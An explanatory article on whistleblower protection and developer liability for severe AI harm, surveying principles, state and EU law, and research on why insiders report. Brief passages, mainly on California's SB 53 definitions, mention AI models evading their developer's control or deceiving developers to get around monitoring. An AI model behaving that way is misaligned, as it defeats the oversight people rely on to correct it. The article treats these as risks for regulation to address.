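# Whistleblower protection and developer liability for severe harm in AI principles and law

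## What AI principles ask for

AI principles are public statements about how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence. Governments, international bodies, companies, professional associations, scientists and campaign groups write them. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 prominent sets, ranging from a 75-word list from Microsoft to a 108,092-word volume from the IEEE, an association of engineers. Most of them include the same broad aims, such as fairness, privacy and accountability.

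Two of the demands in this literature concern dangerous AI systems. The first is to protect whistleblowers, people who learn of wrongdoing or danger through their work and report it to someone able to act. The second is to make developers liable for serious harm their AI systems cause, which means they would have a legal duty to pay for the harm or bear a penalty for it.

An AI model's developer is the organisation that trains it, and a deployer is one that uses it in a product or in its own work, such as a hospital that buys a model to analyse scans. One company can be both. OpenAI, for example, trains its models and sells a chatbot that runs on them. The difference matters for both whistleblower protection and liability, because the developer's staff usually know most about how a model behaved in testing, while the deployer's staff see what happens to patients or customers. Many principles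 use the word "designers", which usually means the developer and sometimes its staff.

Nearly all of these texts are soft law: principles, recommendations and codes that no court enforces directly, whereas regulators and courts can enforce a statute. UNESCO's 193 member states unanimously adopted its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* in 2021, as Kaushik (2021) notes in *UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*. The United States was not a member at the time. But states are to apply the recommendation "on a voluntary basis", and an engineer who loses a job for raising an alarm cannot sue under it. The EU's whistleblower directive, which national laws put into effect, has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. The explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the example of an employee who reports that a powerful general-purpose model has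 inadequate cybersecurity, in breach of Article 55 of the Act, and who therefore has a legal right to protection.

Hagendorff asked whether ethics guidelines affect decisions in AI development and answered, "No, most often not." The sanctions are weak (a damaged reputation, perhaps the loss of membership in a professional body), and he thought companies' own codes could do harm by persuading legislators that binding law was unnecessary. UNESCO was more hopeful, saying that norms "can mature into best practices, laws and regulations". At least one case supports this view. Governor Gavin Newsom of California commissioned a set of principles in 2024, received them in June 2025, and that September signed SB 53, which includes whistleblower protections for staff at the largest AI developers.

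### The main texts, 2019 to 2026

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019. The last of the guidelines' seven requirements is accountability. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises this requirement as mechanisms to ensure responsibility for AI systems and their outcomes. The group wrote its accompanying checklist mainly for developers and deployers. In a single sentence under accountability, the group called for due protection for whistleblowers who report legitimate concerns about an AI system. It also called for accessible redress for people whom a system has unjustly harmed, but did not name who should provide it.

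UNESCO made both demands in consecutive paragraphs of its Recommendation two years later. Paragraph 42 makes "ethical responsibility and liability" attributable to "AI actors corresponding to their role in the life cycle" of a system. Paragraph 43 lists oversight mechanisms, "including whistle-blowers' protection". The term "AI actors" covers companies, universities, individual programmers and even end-users, so the text requires some person or organisation to be responsible without specifying which. UNESCO's members also recommend that states create liability frameworks "where necessary" and refuse legal personality to AI systems, so that nobody can shift the blame to the machine. These provisions concern human rights violations and environmental damage, and they set no threshold of severity.

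The demands became narrower and more forceful in May 2024, when Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. They focused on a few very capable systems and the worst harms these might cause: large-scale social harm, malicious use, and an irreversible loss of human control. Under the heading "Government insight", they called on regulators to mandate whistleblower protections, along with incident reporting, registration of frontier systems and monitoring of supercomputer use. Under "Mitigation", they called on governments to hold a model's developers and owners legally liable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

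That standard also covers harms that foreseeably arise when developers deploy powerful systems "whose behavior they cannot predict". Bengio and colleagues hold that a developer can foresee, in general terms, the consequences of releasing a powerful system it does not understand. The developer therefore could not excuse a particular failure by arguing that nobody understands such models well enough to have foreseen it. They would also have developers make a safety case before taking high-risk steps, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risks stay within acceptable limits. Developers would be liable if their safety claims turned out to be false.

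On 4 June 2024, two weeks after that paper, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell, who had all co-written the *Science* paper, endorsed the letter.

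The signatories' argument starts from what companies know and others do not. AI companies hold information about the capabilities of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, have only weak duties to share it with governments, and have none to share it with the public. They also have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments oversee them effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking (OpenAI's exit agreements had just become a scandal). Nor does ordinary whistleblower law help much, since it concentrates on illegal activity and many of the risks in question are not yet regulated. The letter therefore asks companies for four commitments:

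1. The company neither makes nor enforces agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and does not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It provides a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It supports open criticism and lets staff raise concerns with the public as well as those three recipients, so long as trade secrets stay protected.
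4. It does not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth commitment is the most contentious. The signatories accept that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, they should try it first. Where none exists, the signatories want employees to remain free to go to the public. *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, by signatory William Saunders, defines a risk-related concern as any argument that a system causes harm now or could cause it later, and confidential information as anything non-public about the company, including trade secrets. Under these definitions, the fourth commitment could cover material that the third excludes.

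The letter does not address liability. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, made a different complaint about it in *The open letter a disappointing focus on legalities over critical issues*. He accepted that legal protections were necessary but argued that the signatories had passed over the larger ethical and social effects of AI. He is partly right, since the letter gives those effects only a sentence or two. But the signatories argued that outsiders cannot judge such effects well while the evidence stays inside the companies, and Hammond's complaint does not really answer that argument.

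The principles that Newsom commissioned came a year later. He had requested them in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites the employees' letter and takes up its point that a developer may create a danger without breaking any law, for example by releasing a model without following its own safety policy. The report suggests that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports on a broader range of conduct, and raises the question of whether to protect contractors too. The sixth of its eight key principles includes whistleblower protection as a means of transparency. None of the eight calls for liability, which the report discusses only as an incentive for disclosure, since companies that publish and verify their safety practices may reduce their exposure to lawsuits.

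Outside the West, official texts of the same period divide responsibility along the chain from developer to user. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, called in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) for developers, service providers and users each to "assume their respective responsibilities for AI safety". The second version covers catastrophic risks and open-source models in more depth, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025). India's government published its *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025. According to Mondaq's *Marking the Beginning India's First Step Towards AI Regulation*, they create no new penalties or offences. Existing data protection, criminal and consumer law applies to harm from AI, and each actor is accountable for its own part. This is close to UNESCO's "corresponding to their role" and falls short of a special duty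 on developers.

Guidance for ordinary businesses and public offices has also begun to include whistleblowing. In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) for suppliers, developers and users of AI. One of its sixteen practical examples of good internal management is to develop or adapt "complaint or whistleblower procedures for staff". Such procedures do not in themselves protect staff from reprisals, and the OECD adds that not every example will suit every company. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) reports on an advisory roadmap for North Carolina, where the state itself is the deployer. The roadmap recommends that every cabinet agency have an AI liaison by December 2027, whose tasks would include upholding whistleblower protections.

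*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), the most recent of the main texts, goes furthest on liability. A coalition met in New Orleans in January 2026 to ratify its 33 principles. Its supporters, listed in Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), range from the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the American Federation of Teachers to the Congress of Christian Leaders, and from Ralph Nader to Steve Bannon. The declaration holds both developers and deployers legally liable for defects, for misstating what a system can do, and for "inadequate safety controls". It calls for time limits on lawsuits that allow for harms that emerge slowly, and it rejects deployers' use of AI as a "liability shield". It also calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children.

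The document has no whistleblower clause. Its closest principle is "failure transparency", under which people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm and who is responsible, which helps once harm has occurred. The omission is a little surprising, since several labour unions backed the document.

### Do principles increasingly ask for both?

| Text | Addressee | Harm | Reporting | Liability |
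|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, 2019 | Developers and deployers | Adverse impacts of any size | Due protection, in one sentence | Redress, payer unnamed |
| UNESCO, 2021 | States, then all AI actors | Harm to rights and environment | Protection as part of oversight | According to each actor's role |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | Mainly governments | Extreme and large-scale harm | Mandatory protection | For foreseeable, preventable harm and false safety claims |
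| *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2024 | Frontier AI companies | Any risk-related concern | Four commitments | None |
| Bommasani and colleagues, 2025 | State policymakers | Material risks of frontier models | Protection, perhaps beyond illegal acts | None among the key principles |
| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Developers, deployers, executives | Defects, weak controls, catastrophe, harm to children | None | Legal liability and criminal penalties |

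People who follow the field often say that AI principles increasingly ask for both whistleblower protection and developer liability for severe harm, and Hagendorff's count is the best baseline for testing this. Of his 21 guidelines, 17 discussed accountability and two discussed whistleblower protection: the 2018 report of the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, and the first full edition of the IEEE's volume. Both are among the four longest documents in the set. Except in very brief guidelines, he counted a topic only if it got at least a paragraph, so a single sentence like the EU group's would not qualify. The true number of mentions in 2019 was therefore probably somewhat higher than two.

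Against that baseline, whistleblowing seems to have become a more central concern. It appears in UNESCO's text, the *Science* paper, the California principles and the OECD's guidance, and one open letter is devoted entirely to it. But these are prominent texts, not a sample like Hagendorff's, so they can't be used to estimate a rate of growth.

Liability is harder to judge, because nearly all guidelines already called for "accountability" in 2019, often meaning something milder. Hagendorff placed it among the aims that engineers believed they could meet with technical tools, such as software that explains a model's output. Its appearance in 17 guidelines therefore doesn't show that they called for developers to pay damages. The demands have since become more specific. The EU group wrote of responsibility and redress, while the New Orleans coalition wrote of defects, limitation periods and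 conduct by executives that warrants prison.

UNESCO and Bengio and colleagues each clearly ask for both whistleblower protection and developer liability in one document, and the EU group does so weakly. The three main texts since then each ask for only one. So the claim that AI principles ask for both is fair about the literature as a whole but wrong about the typical recent text. Authorship may explain much of the split. The employees wrote about what was stopping them from speaking, the California group aimed to improve the evidence available to policymakers, and the New Orleans coalition spoke for people who might be harmed.

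### Why the two demands belong together

The argument for combining whistleblower protection with developer liability is that the first brings out information and the second gives developers a reason to act on it. Suppose an engineer finds that a new model gives far more help with making a pathogen than the developer's published tests suggest. If the engineer keeps quiet, regulators won't know to step in. If the engineer warns managers but the company would not be liable for an outbreak, they may believe the warning and still release the model, because delay would cost the company money and an outbreak would mostly harm other people. Liability would make the company pay for some of that harm, creating what Bengio and colleagues call "much-needed incentives to invest in safety".

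Liability depends just as much on developers' internal information. If a developer is liable only for harm it could reasonably have foreseen, someone has to establish what it could have foreseen, and the evidence is in internal test results and messages. UNESCO treats transparency as necessary for liability regimes "to work effectively", but Bommasani and colleagues concede that transparency "in itself does not guarantee accountability or redress".

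The two can also conflict. If a written warning may serve in court as proof that the developer foresaw the danger, the company has a motive to discourage written warnings or get rid of the people who write them. Liability without whistleblower protection could therefore leave outsiders knowing less than before, which is a reason to introduce the protection first, or at least at the same time.

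## Why insiders' reports matter, and what makes people report

The case for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies depends on five premises:

1. People who work on an AI system learn of its dangers before anyone else.
2. Outsiders cannot discover those dangers in time by other means.
3. Fear of retaliation keeps many insiders silent.
4. Protection leads more of them to speak.
5. Their reports lead somebody to correct the problem.

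Retaliation here means any harm an employer does to a person because of a report, from dismissal to the loss of shares. The moral argument that employers shouldn't punish people for exposing wrongdoing doesn't rely on any of these premises. But the argument that protection will make AI safer needs all five, and very little of the evidence for them comes from AI companies. Most comes from accounting fraud, false claims for government money, workplace safety and laboratory games.

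### Who sees the danger first

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company whose new model beats its competitors on many benchmarks. In a routine internal test, evaluators find that users could get the model to plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around and publicly misrepresents the test results. Until someone carries out an attack, only the evaluators and the people they have told know about the danger.

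*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, using about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed it. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's own management or board. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, 7%. The study counts only whoever exposed a fraud first, so Enron is attributed to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* and not to Sherron Watkins, whom the media called the whistleblower. Dyck and colleagues attribute the employees' share to the fact that employees come across fraud while doing their jobs, whereas investors and securities regulators have to look for it.

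The best objection to the argument for insiders comes from the same study. Having inside information made a group 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers weighted the frauds by the fines and settlements that followed. The same weighting raised journalists' share of exposures from 13% to 24%. When enough is at stake, outsiders apparently keep investigating until they find something. The objection applies to AI because the harms in question are very large. But a huge fraud eventually shows up in accounts and share prices, and the study could only include frauds that somebody had exposed. A dangerous ability in an unreleased model may leave no sign outside the company, so inside access probably matters more in AI than in finance.

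Outsiders cannot easily see what happens inside AI companies. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, attribute this to the speed of progress, the difficulty of understanding how models work, a shortage of technical staff in government, and distrust between Washington and Silicon Valley. Katyal argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that trade secrecy adds to the problem because it lets companies shield proprietary algorithms from scrutiny. The people harmed may not notice either. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a charge alleging that a Facebook tool let employers show job advertisements only to men. Plaintiffs were hard to find because women had no way of knowing which advertisements they had missed.

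An alternative is to require outside audits and testing before release. Bullock and Arnold accept that these would help, but in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53, they noted that the United States had made few such measures mandatory. They also note that the SEC, which has far greater powers to demand information, has still found it worthwhile to pay more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers. Independent researchers can test a model themselves once it is public. Outsiders are at the greatest disadvantage in learning about models that a company has not released or uses only internally, and in learning what its managers knew when they made a decision.

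### What keeps people silent

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) is the most detailed study of whistleblowers aimed at AI policy. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington organisation. They excluded cases from before 1970, and their sample runs from 1978 to 2020 and spans 15 industries. For each case, they typically spent between 90 minutes and three hours filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. Some facts were missing, so many of their results are ranges. They counted every unknown as a "no" for the lower figure and as a "yes" for the upper figure.

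Between 57% and 67% of these whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%), and four people received death threats. Reporting damaged careers in about half the cases (43–57%) and helped them in 17–30%. At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, but motives were often mixed. At least a third also held a grudge, and 27% had some financial reason. Only four people, or 13%, sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

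Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation and half went outside, but by their last report at least 83% had gone outside. People seem to turn to regulators or journalists after their own organisation has failed to act. At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem.

These figures have serious limits, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. Everyone in the sample spoke up and got attention, so the sample can't show how many people stay silent or what would have changed their minds. The researchers did collect information on colleagues who kept quiet, but it was too sparse to publish. Famous cases also can't show the normal rate of retaliation, because severe retaliation makes a good news story, while cases in which a manager quietly fixes the problem don't become famous. The anonymity figure is probably too low, because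 whistleblowers who give their names are easier to write about. Even a random sample of 30 would leave a margin of error of about 18 percentage points around the retaliation figure.

The finding on moral motives is also open to doubt, since whistleblowers have reason to present themselves well. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case. They also cite a 2010 study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who stood to receive large payments but gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons.

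Larger samples also show a lot of retaliation. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, examined lawsuits in which employees accused companies of defrauding the US government. More than a third of the employees said the company had fired them, about 16% reported harassment, and only 21% said they had suffered no retaliation. But these are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and people who suffered retaliation may be more likely to sue. Dyck and colleagues found that 82% of employees who exposed a fraud under their own names lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed, but that figure is based on just 17 people.

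What happens to whistleblowers is only indirect evidence about why others keep quiet, and fear of retaliation may not be the main reason. In the 30 cases, at least 43% of the whistleblowers feared retaliation, at least 47% faced social pressure, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act. Heese and Leonelli note in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (2025) that employees often don't know that regulators run whistleblowing programmes, or doubt that regulators will investigate.

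The little testimony available from AI companies contains all of these worries. Wilson and colleagues quote an anonymous survey in which one employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another did not know how to report to the government and believed that doing so would have breached a confidentiality agreement. A law against retaliation would do little for the second employee unless someone also explained it, so Beri and Baker want an AI whistleblower office to offer advice and require training within the industry.

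### Whether protection works

The best field evidence that safer whistleblowers report more is indirect. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator after large increases in US unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. The effect was strongest at companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, which suggests that fear had kept people quiet. A legal right could have a weaker effect, because it may take years of litigation to enforce, while unemployment benefits arrive fairly soon after a dismissal.

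The main evidence on the other side concerns the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protected employees of listed US companies who reported fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that the share of exposed frauds revealed by employees fell afterwards, from 18% to 13%. They suggest that job protection is small compensation for ostracism, can't guarantee a promotion, and is useless if the fraud bankrupts the company. These are good reasons to doubt that a ban on dismissal is enough. But the fall itself proves little, because employees' share can fall even if they report as many frauds as before. Auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period. If auditors had exposed more frauds and everyone else had exposed the same number, the employees' share would still have dropped to between 14% and 15%. Several other reforms also took effect at about the same time.

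More reports are useful only if somebody acts on them. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) tested this in a laboratory experiment in which an employer could break the rules, an employee could report it, and a prosecutor decided whether to investigate. In one version the employer could then dismiss the employee, and in another any report shielded the employee from dismissal. Protection increased reporting, as expected, but prosecutors became less responsive to reports, and the predicted improvements in detection and deterrence did not appear. Some employees filed unfounded reports to save their jobs, but further versions showed that this could not fully explain the prosecutors' reaction.

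Real investigators appear to do better. In the study of unemployment benefits, violations and penalties rose along with complaints, so at least some of the additional complaints were valid. ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) describes research in which a whistleblower's involvement was associated with an 8.5% higher likelihood of monetary sanctions against the company. But stronger cases may attract whistleblowers, so this doesn't prove that they caused the penalties. There is also some evidence that rewarding whistleblowers deters fraud. According to Chicago Booth, a business school, one researcher found that exposure to state laws that pay whistleblowers reduced a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7%.

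Reports can also lead companies to fix problems without a regulator. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports made through internal hotlines at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Stubben and Welch gave figures from an earlier draft in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). An increase of one standard deviation in a hotline's use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over the next three years.

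Their explanation is that managers hear about problems early enough to fix them. Another possible explanation is that good managers both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, which fits the draft's finding that companies with weak governance used their hotlines less. The subject matter is also very different from AI risk. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8% concerned workplace safety, and fewer than 1% concerned accounting. A manager can deal with a harassment complaint without giving up the company's main product, but acting on a report that a new model is too dangerous to release would mean giving that product up.

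Companies appear to respond much worse when the problem is profitable. The employees in Dey and colleagues' sample said that their companies mostly ignored the alleged fraud, tried to cover it up in 10% of cases, and opened an internal investigation in only 6%. These are again one side's claims, and an employee whose company fixed the problem would have had less reason to sue. Even so, the assumption that reports lead to correction seems safe only where the recipient has both the power and a reason to act.

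### Paying people to report

Protection at best leaves whistleblowers no worse off than before, while reward schemes pay them. The SEC's scheme is open to anyone with information about a breach of securities law. As Berger and Lee explain, if a tip leads to successful enforcement with sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive 10–30% of the money collected.

The False Claims Act, an older scheme, dates from the American Civil War, when suppliers were cheating the Union Army. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when a company defrauds it. The Justice Department investigates in secret and decides whether to join the case, and the person who sued usually gets 15–30% of what the government recovers. Dyck and colleagues used this law to test whether money makes employees more likely to expose fraud. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where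 the government pays many of the bills and such suits are common, compared with 14% in other industries. Frivolous lawsuits were no more common in healthcare than elsewhere.

But healthcare differs from other industries in many ways. Dey and colleagues found a cleaner test in more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits filed between 1994 and 2012. Each US appeals court binds the lower courts in its own region, and three appeals court decisions, issued at different times, made suing more rewarding for whistleblowers in some regions but not others. The researchers could therefore compare courts where these incentives had risen with courts where they had not.

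Higher rewards brought 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department's investigations grew 36.5% longer, and the percentages of cases that it joined and that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3%. If the extra suits had been mostly meritless, the department should have dismissed them quickly and the settlement rate should have fallen. A backlog could explain the longer investigations, but not the additional settlements. In an earlier draft, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) raised the concern that many suits were meritless, because only 30% ended in a settlement. That may well be true of the scheme as a whole, but the higher rewards did not make the problem worse.

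Rewards also make up for some of the harm to whistleblowers. Those in the 2021 study lost up to 8.6% of their yearly income, or about $6,500, compared with similar colleagues, and could expect a reward of about $140,000. That would cover more than twenty years of the loss, but it may be much less than an employee would lose by leaving a leading AI developer, where they may give up shares worth millions. Beri and Baker cite a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. They suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share of penalties than the SEC's 10–30%, unless the penalties are very large. They add that the reward should always be smaller than the penalty, because otherwise an employee and a company could agree to break the law, collect the reward and split the profit.

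All of these schemes pay a share of a penalty, which makes them a poor fit for many AI dangers. In Bullock and Arnold's example of the model that can plan cyberattacks, it is unclear whether the company has broken any law (a later section takes up this gap). If it hasn't, there is no fine to share and so no reward. An employee might still earn a reward by showing that the company had misled its investors about safety. Wilson and colleagues describe a 2024 complaint to the SEC by OpenAI employees that relied partly on that theory, but they note that a company that never promised to be safe has not misled anyone. A legislature could offer a fixed sum for reports of lawful dangers, but an official would then have to decide how serious a danger was without any penalty to measure it by. Until binding safety rules carry large fines, rewards can do much less for AI than they have done for finance.

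### False alarms, leaks and candour

Critics of whistleblower laws worry first about false tips. Weak performers may file a complaint to make themselves harder to fire, as some participants did in the laboratory experiment, and a reward gives people another reason to exaggerate. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. False tips do little harm if officials reject them, but if regulators punished companies based on them, obeying the law would no longer protect a company. In its 2024 financial year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 people.

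That reply depends on an office with enough staff to screen out bad tips, and critics say the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to do this. AI tips may be even harder to judge, because a claim that a model could help someone make a weapon is a forecast, whereas a claim of fraud concerns something that has already happened. But the possible harm is also much greater, and investigating a hundred false alarms would do far less harm than missing one true warning of a catastrophe. The objection is therefore a much better reason to hire enough experts than to leave employees unprotected.

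Bullock and Arnold accept that a very broad law could let a disgruntled employee hand valuable technical secrets to a competitor, so they would protect only reports made within the company or to suitable officials. Wilson and colleagues add that an employee can often reveal a dangerous test result without revealing how the model works, and that there are few known cases of whistleblowers giving away trade secrets. Limiting protection in this way deals with most of the problem, as long as the government can keep the reports secret. But it would not protect employees who go to the press. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* called for that protection where other processes had failed.

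The hardest objection to test is that protection makes people inside a company less open with one another. Stubben and Welch mention that managers may fear that anonymous reports will replace frank conversations, and that a hotline will create a written record for opponents to use in court. A safety team that suspects a member of preparing a report might put less in writing, so everyone would know less about the model.

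Rewards could add to the problem by drawing people straight to the regulator. After the Dodd-Frank Act created the SEC's rewards in 2010, accounting complaints became a smaller share of internal reports, although other kinds of complaint may have grown faster. But Dey and colleagues found that when rewards rose in False Claims Act cases, whistleblowers were still as likely to have raised the matter internally first. No comparable study covers the informal conversations in which engineers tell each other that a test result looks bad, and losing those would hurt a safety team most.

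## What counts as severe harm

AI principles can call for safeguards against "severe" or "extreme" harm without setting a threshold. Legislators have to be more exact, because an employee's legal protection, a company's duty to report or a victim's claim may depend on that threshold. American states have mostly defined it by the number of casualties and dollar amounts. The European Union treats a single death as sufficient for one purpose and sets no number for another.

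### American thresholds

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large" ones, with over $500 million in yearly revenue, have extra duties. The law's central term is "catastrophic risk". Under the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

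- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity by the federal government.

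A separate term, "critical safety incident", covers four kinds of events that have already happened. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true. The second is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury to even one person. The third is harm that results when someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

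SB 53 uses the terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" to set reporting rules, and neither term requires a developer to compensate victims. The law protects "covered employees" who report a catastrophic risk that they reasonably believe creates a specific and substantial danger to the public. These are employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer must report critical safety incidents. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), it has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

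New York and Illinois have adopted almost the same definitions. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident. The RAISE Act doesn't count a fall in share value as property loss. Without that rule, a drop in a large AI company's share price after bad news could pass the $1 billion threshold without anyone being hurt. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, whereas SB 315 protects covered employees.

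A different Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would shield developers from liability for "critical harm" under certain conditions. It defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of two ways, one of which is the use of AI to develop mass-casualty weapons. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) instead describes that use as a critical harm in itself. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, and it has not become law.

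Raising the threshold has opposite effects in the two kinds of law. Employees could safely report fewer dangers under SB 53, while SB 3444 would protect developers less, since a company whose model caused 99 deaths would face ordinary liability rules.

### European definitions

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its result. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, it covers incidents in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a person's death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

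Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, sets deadlines, which Kodama and Chen list as two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

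"Systemic risk" refers to potential harm. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act ties the term to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and to significant effects that can spread at scale. *Recital 110*, an explanatory paragraph, gives examples ranging from major accidents to harm to democratic processes, but sets no minimum number of victims. Developers must assess and reduce these risks, and signatories of the Code promise not to retaliate against people who report them to the authorities on reasonable grounds.

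| Term | Size of harm | Route | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (California, Illinois) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in one incident | Mass-casualty weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes, escape from control | Right to report, for covered employees |
| Catastrophic risk (New York) | Same | Same | No right to report in the Act itself |
| Critical safety incident (all three states) | From one injury upwards; none for some deception | Loss of control, interference with weights, deception, or a catastrophic risk that comes true | Duty to report: 15 days in California, 72 hours elsewhere |
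| Critical harm (Illinois SB 3444, not law) | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Mass-casualty weapons, or crimes without human intervention | Liability rule that would shield developers |
| Serious incident (EU) | One death, or other serious harm | Any | Duty to report |
| Systemic risk (EU) | No number | High-impact capabilities of general-purpose models | Duty to assess and reduce the risk; right to report under the Code |

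### Hard cases

Suppose a safety engineer in California believes that a model will help to kill 49 people in a single attack. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the most detailed critique of the law's reporting provisions, points out that this danger seems too small to report as a catastrophic risk under the law's wording. The threshold is more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined, so 49 deaths and two serious injuries would be enough. An engineer whose concern falls below that threshold needs another ground for protection, such as evidence that the company has broken the law. In the EU, a single death would be a serious incident, but only once it had happened.

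Suppose a chatbot's dangerous advice about medicines contributes to several hundred deaths over a year, each after a different conversation. LawAI warns that deaths through separate channels and at different times might not arise from a "single incident". An employee could argue that the incident was one faulty update to the model. Even then, the model must have done one of the listed things, and bad medical advice isn't on the list. SB 3444 has no single-incident condition, but the ways a harm can qualify under it are also narrow. The EU's definition handles this case much better, because every death counts separately. Lawsuits over individual deaths, which a later section covers, don't require a minimum number of victims either.

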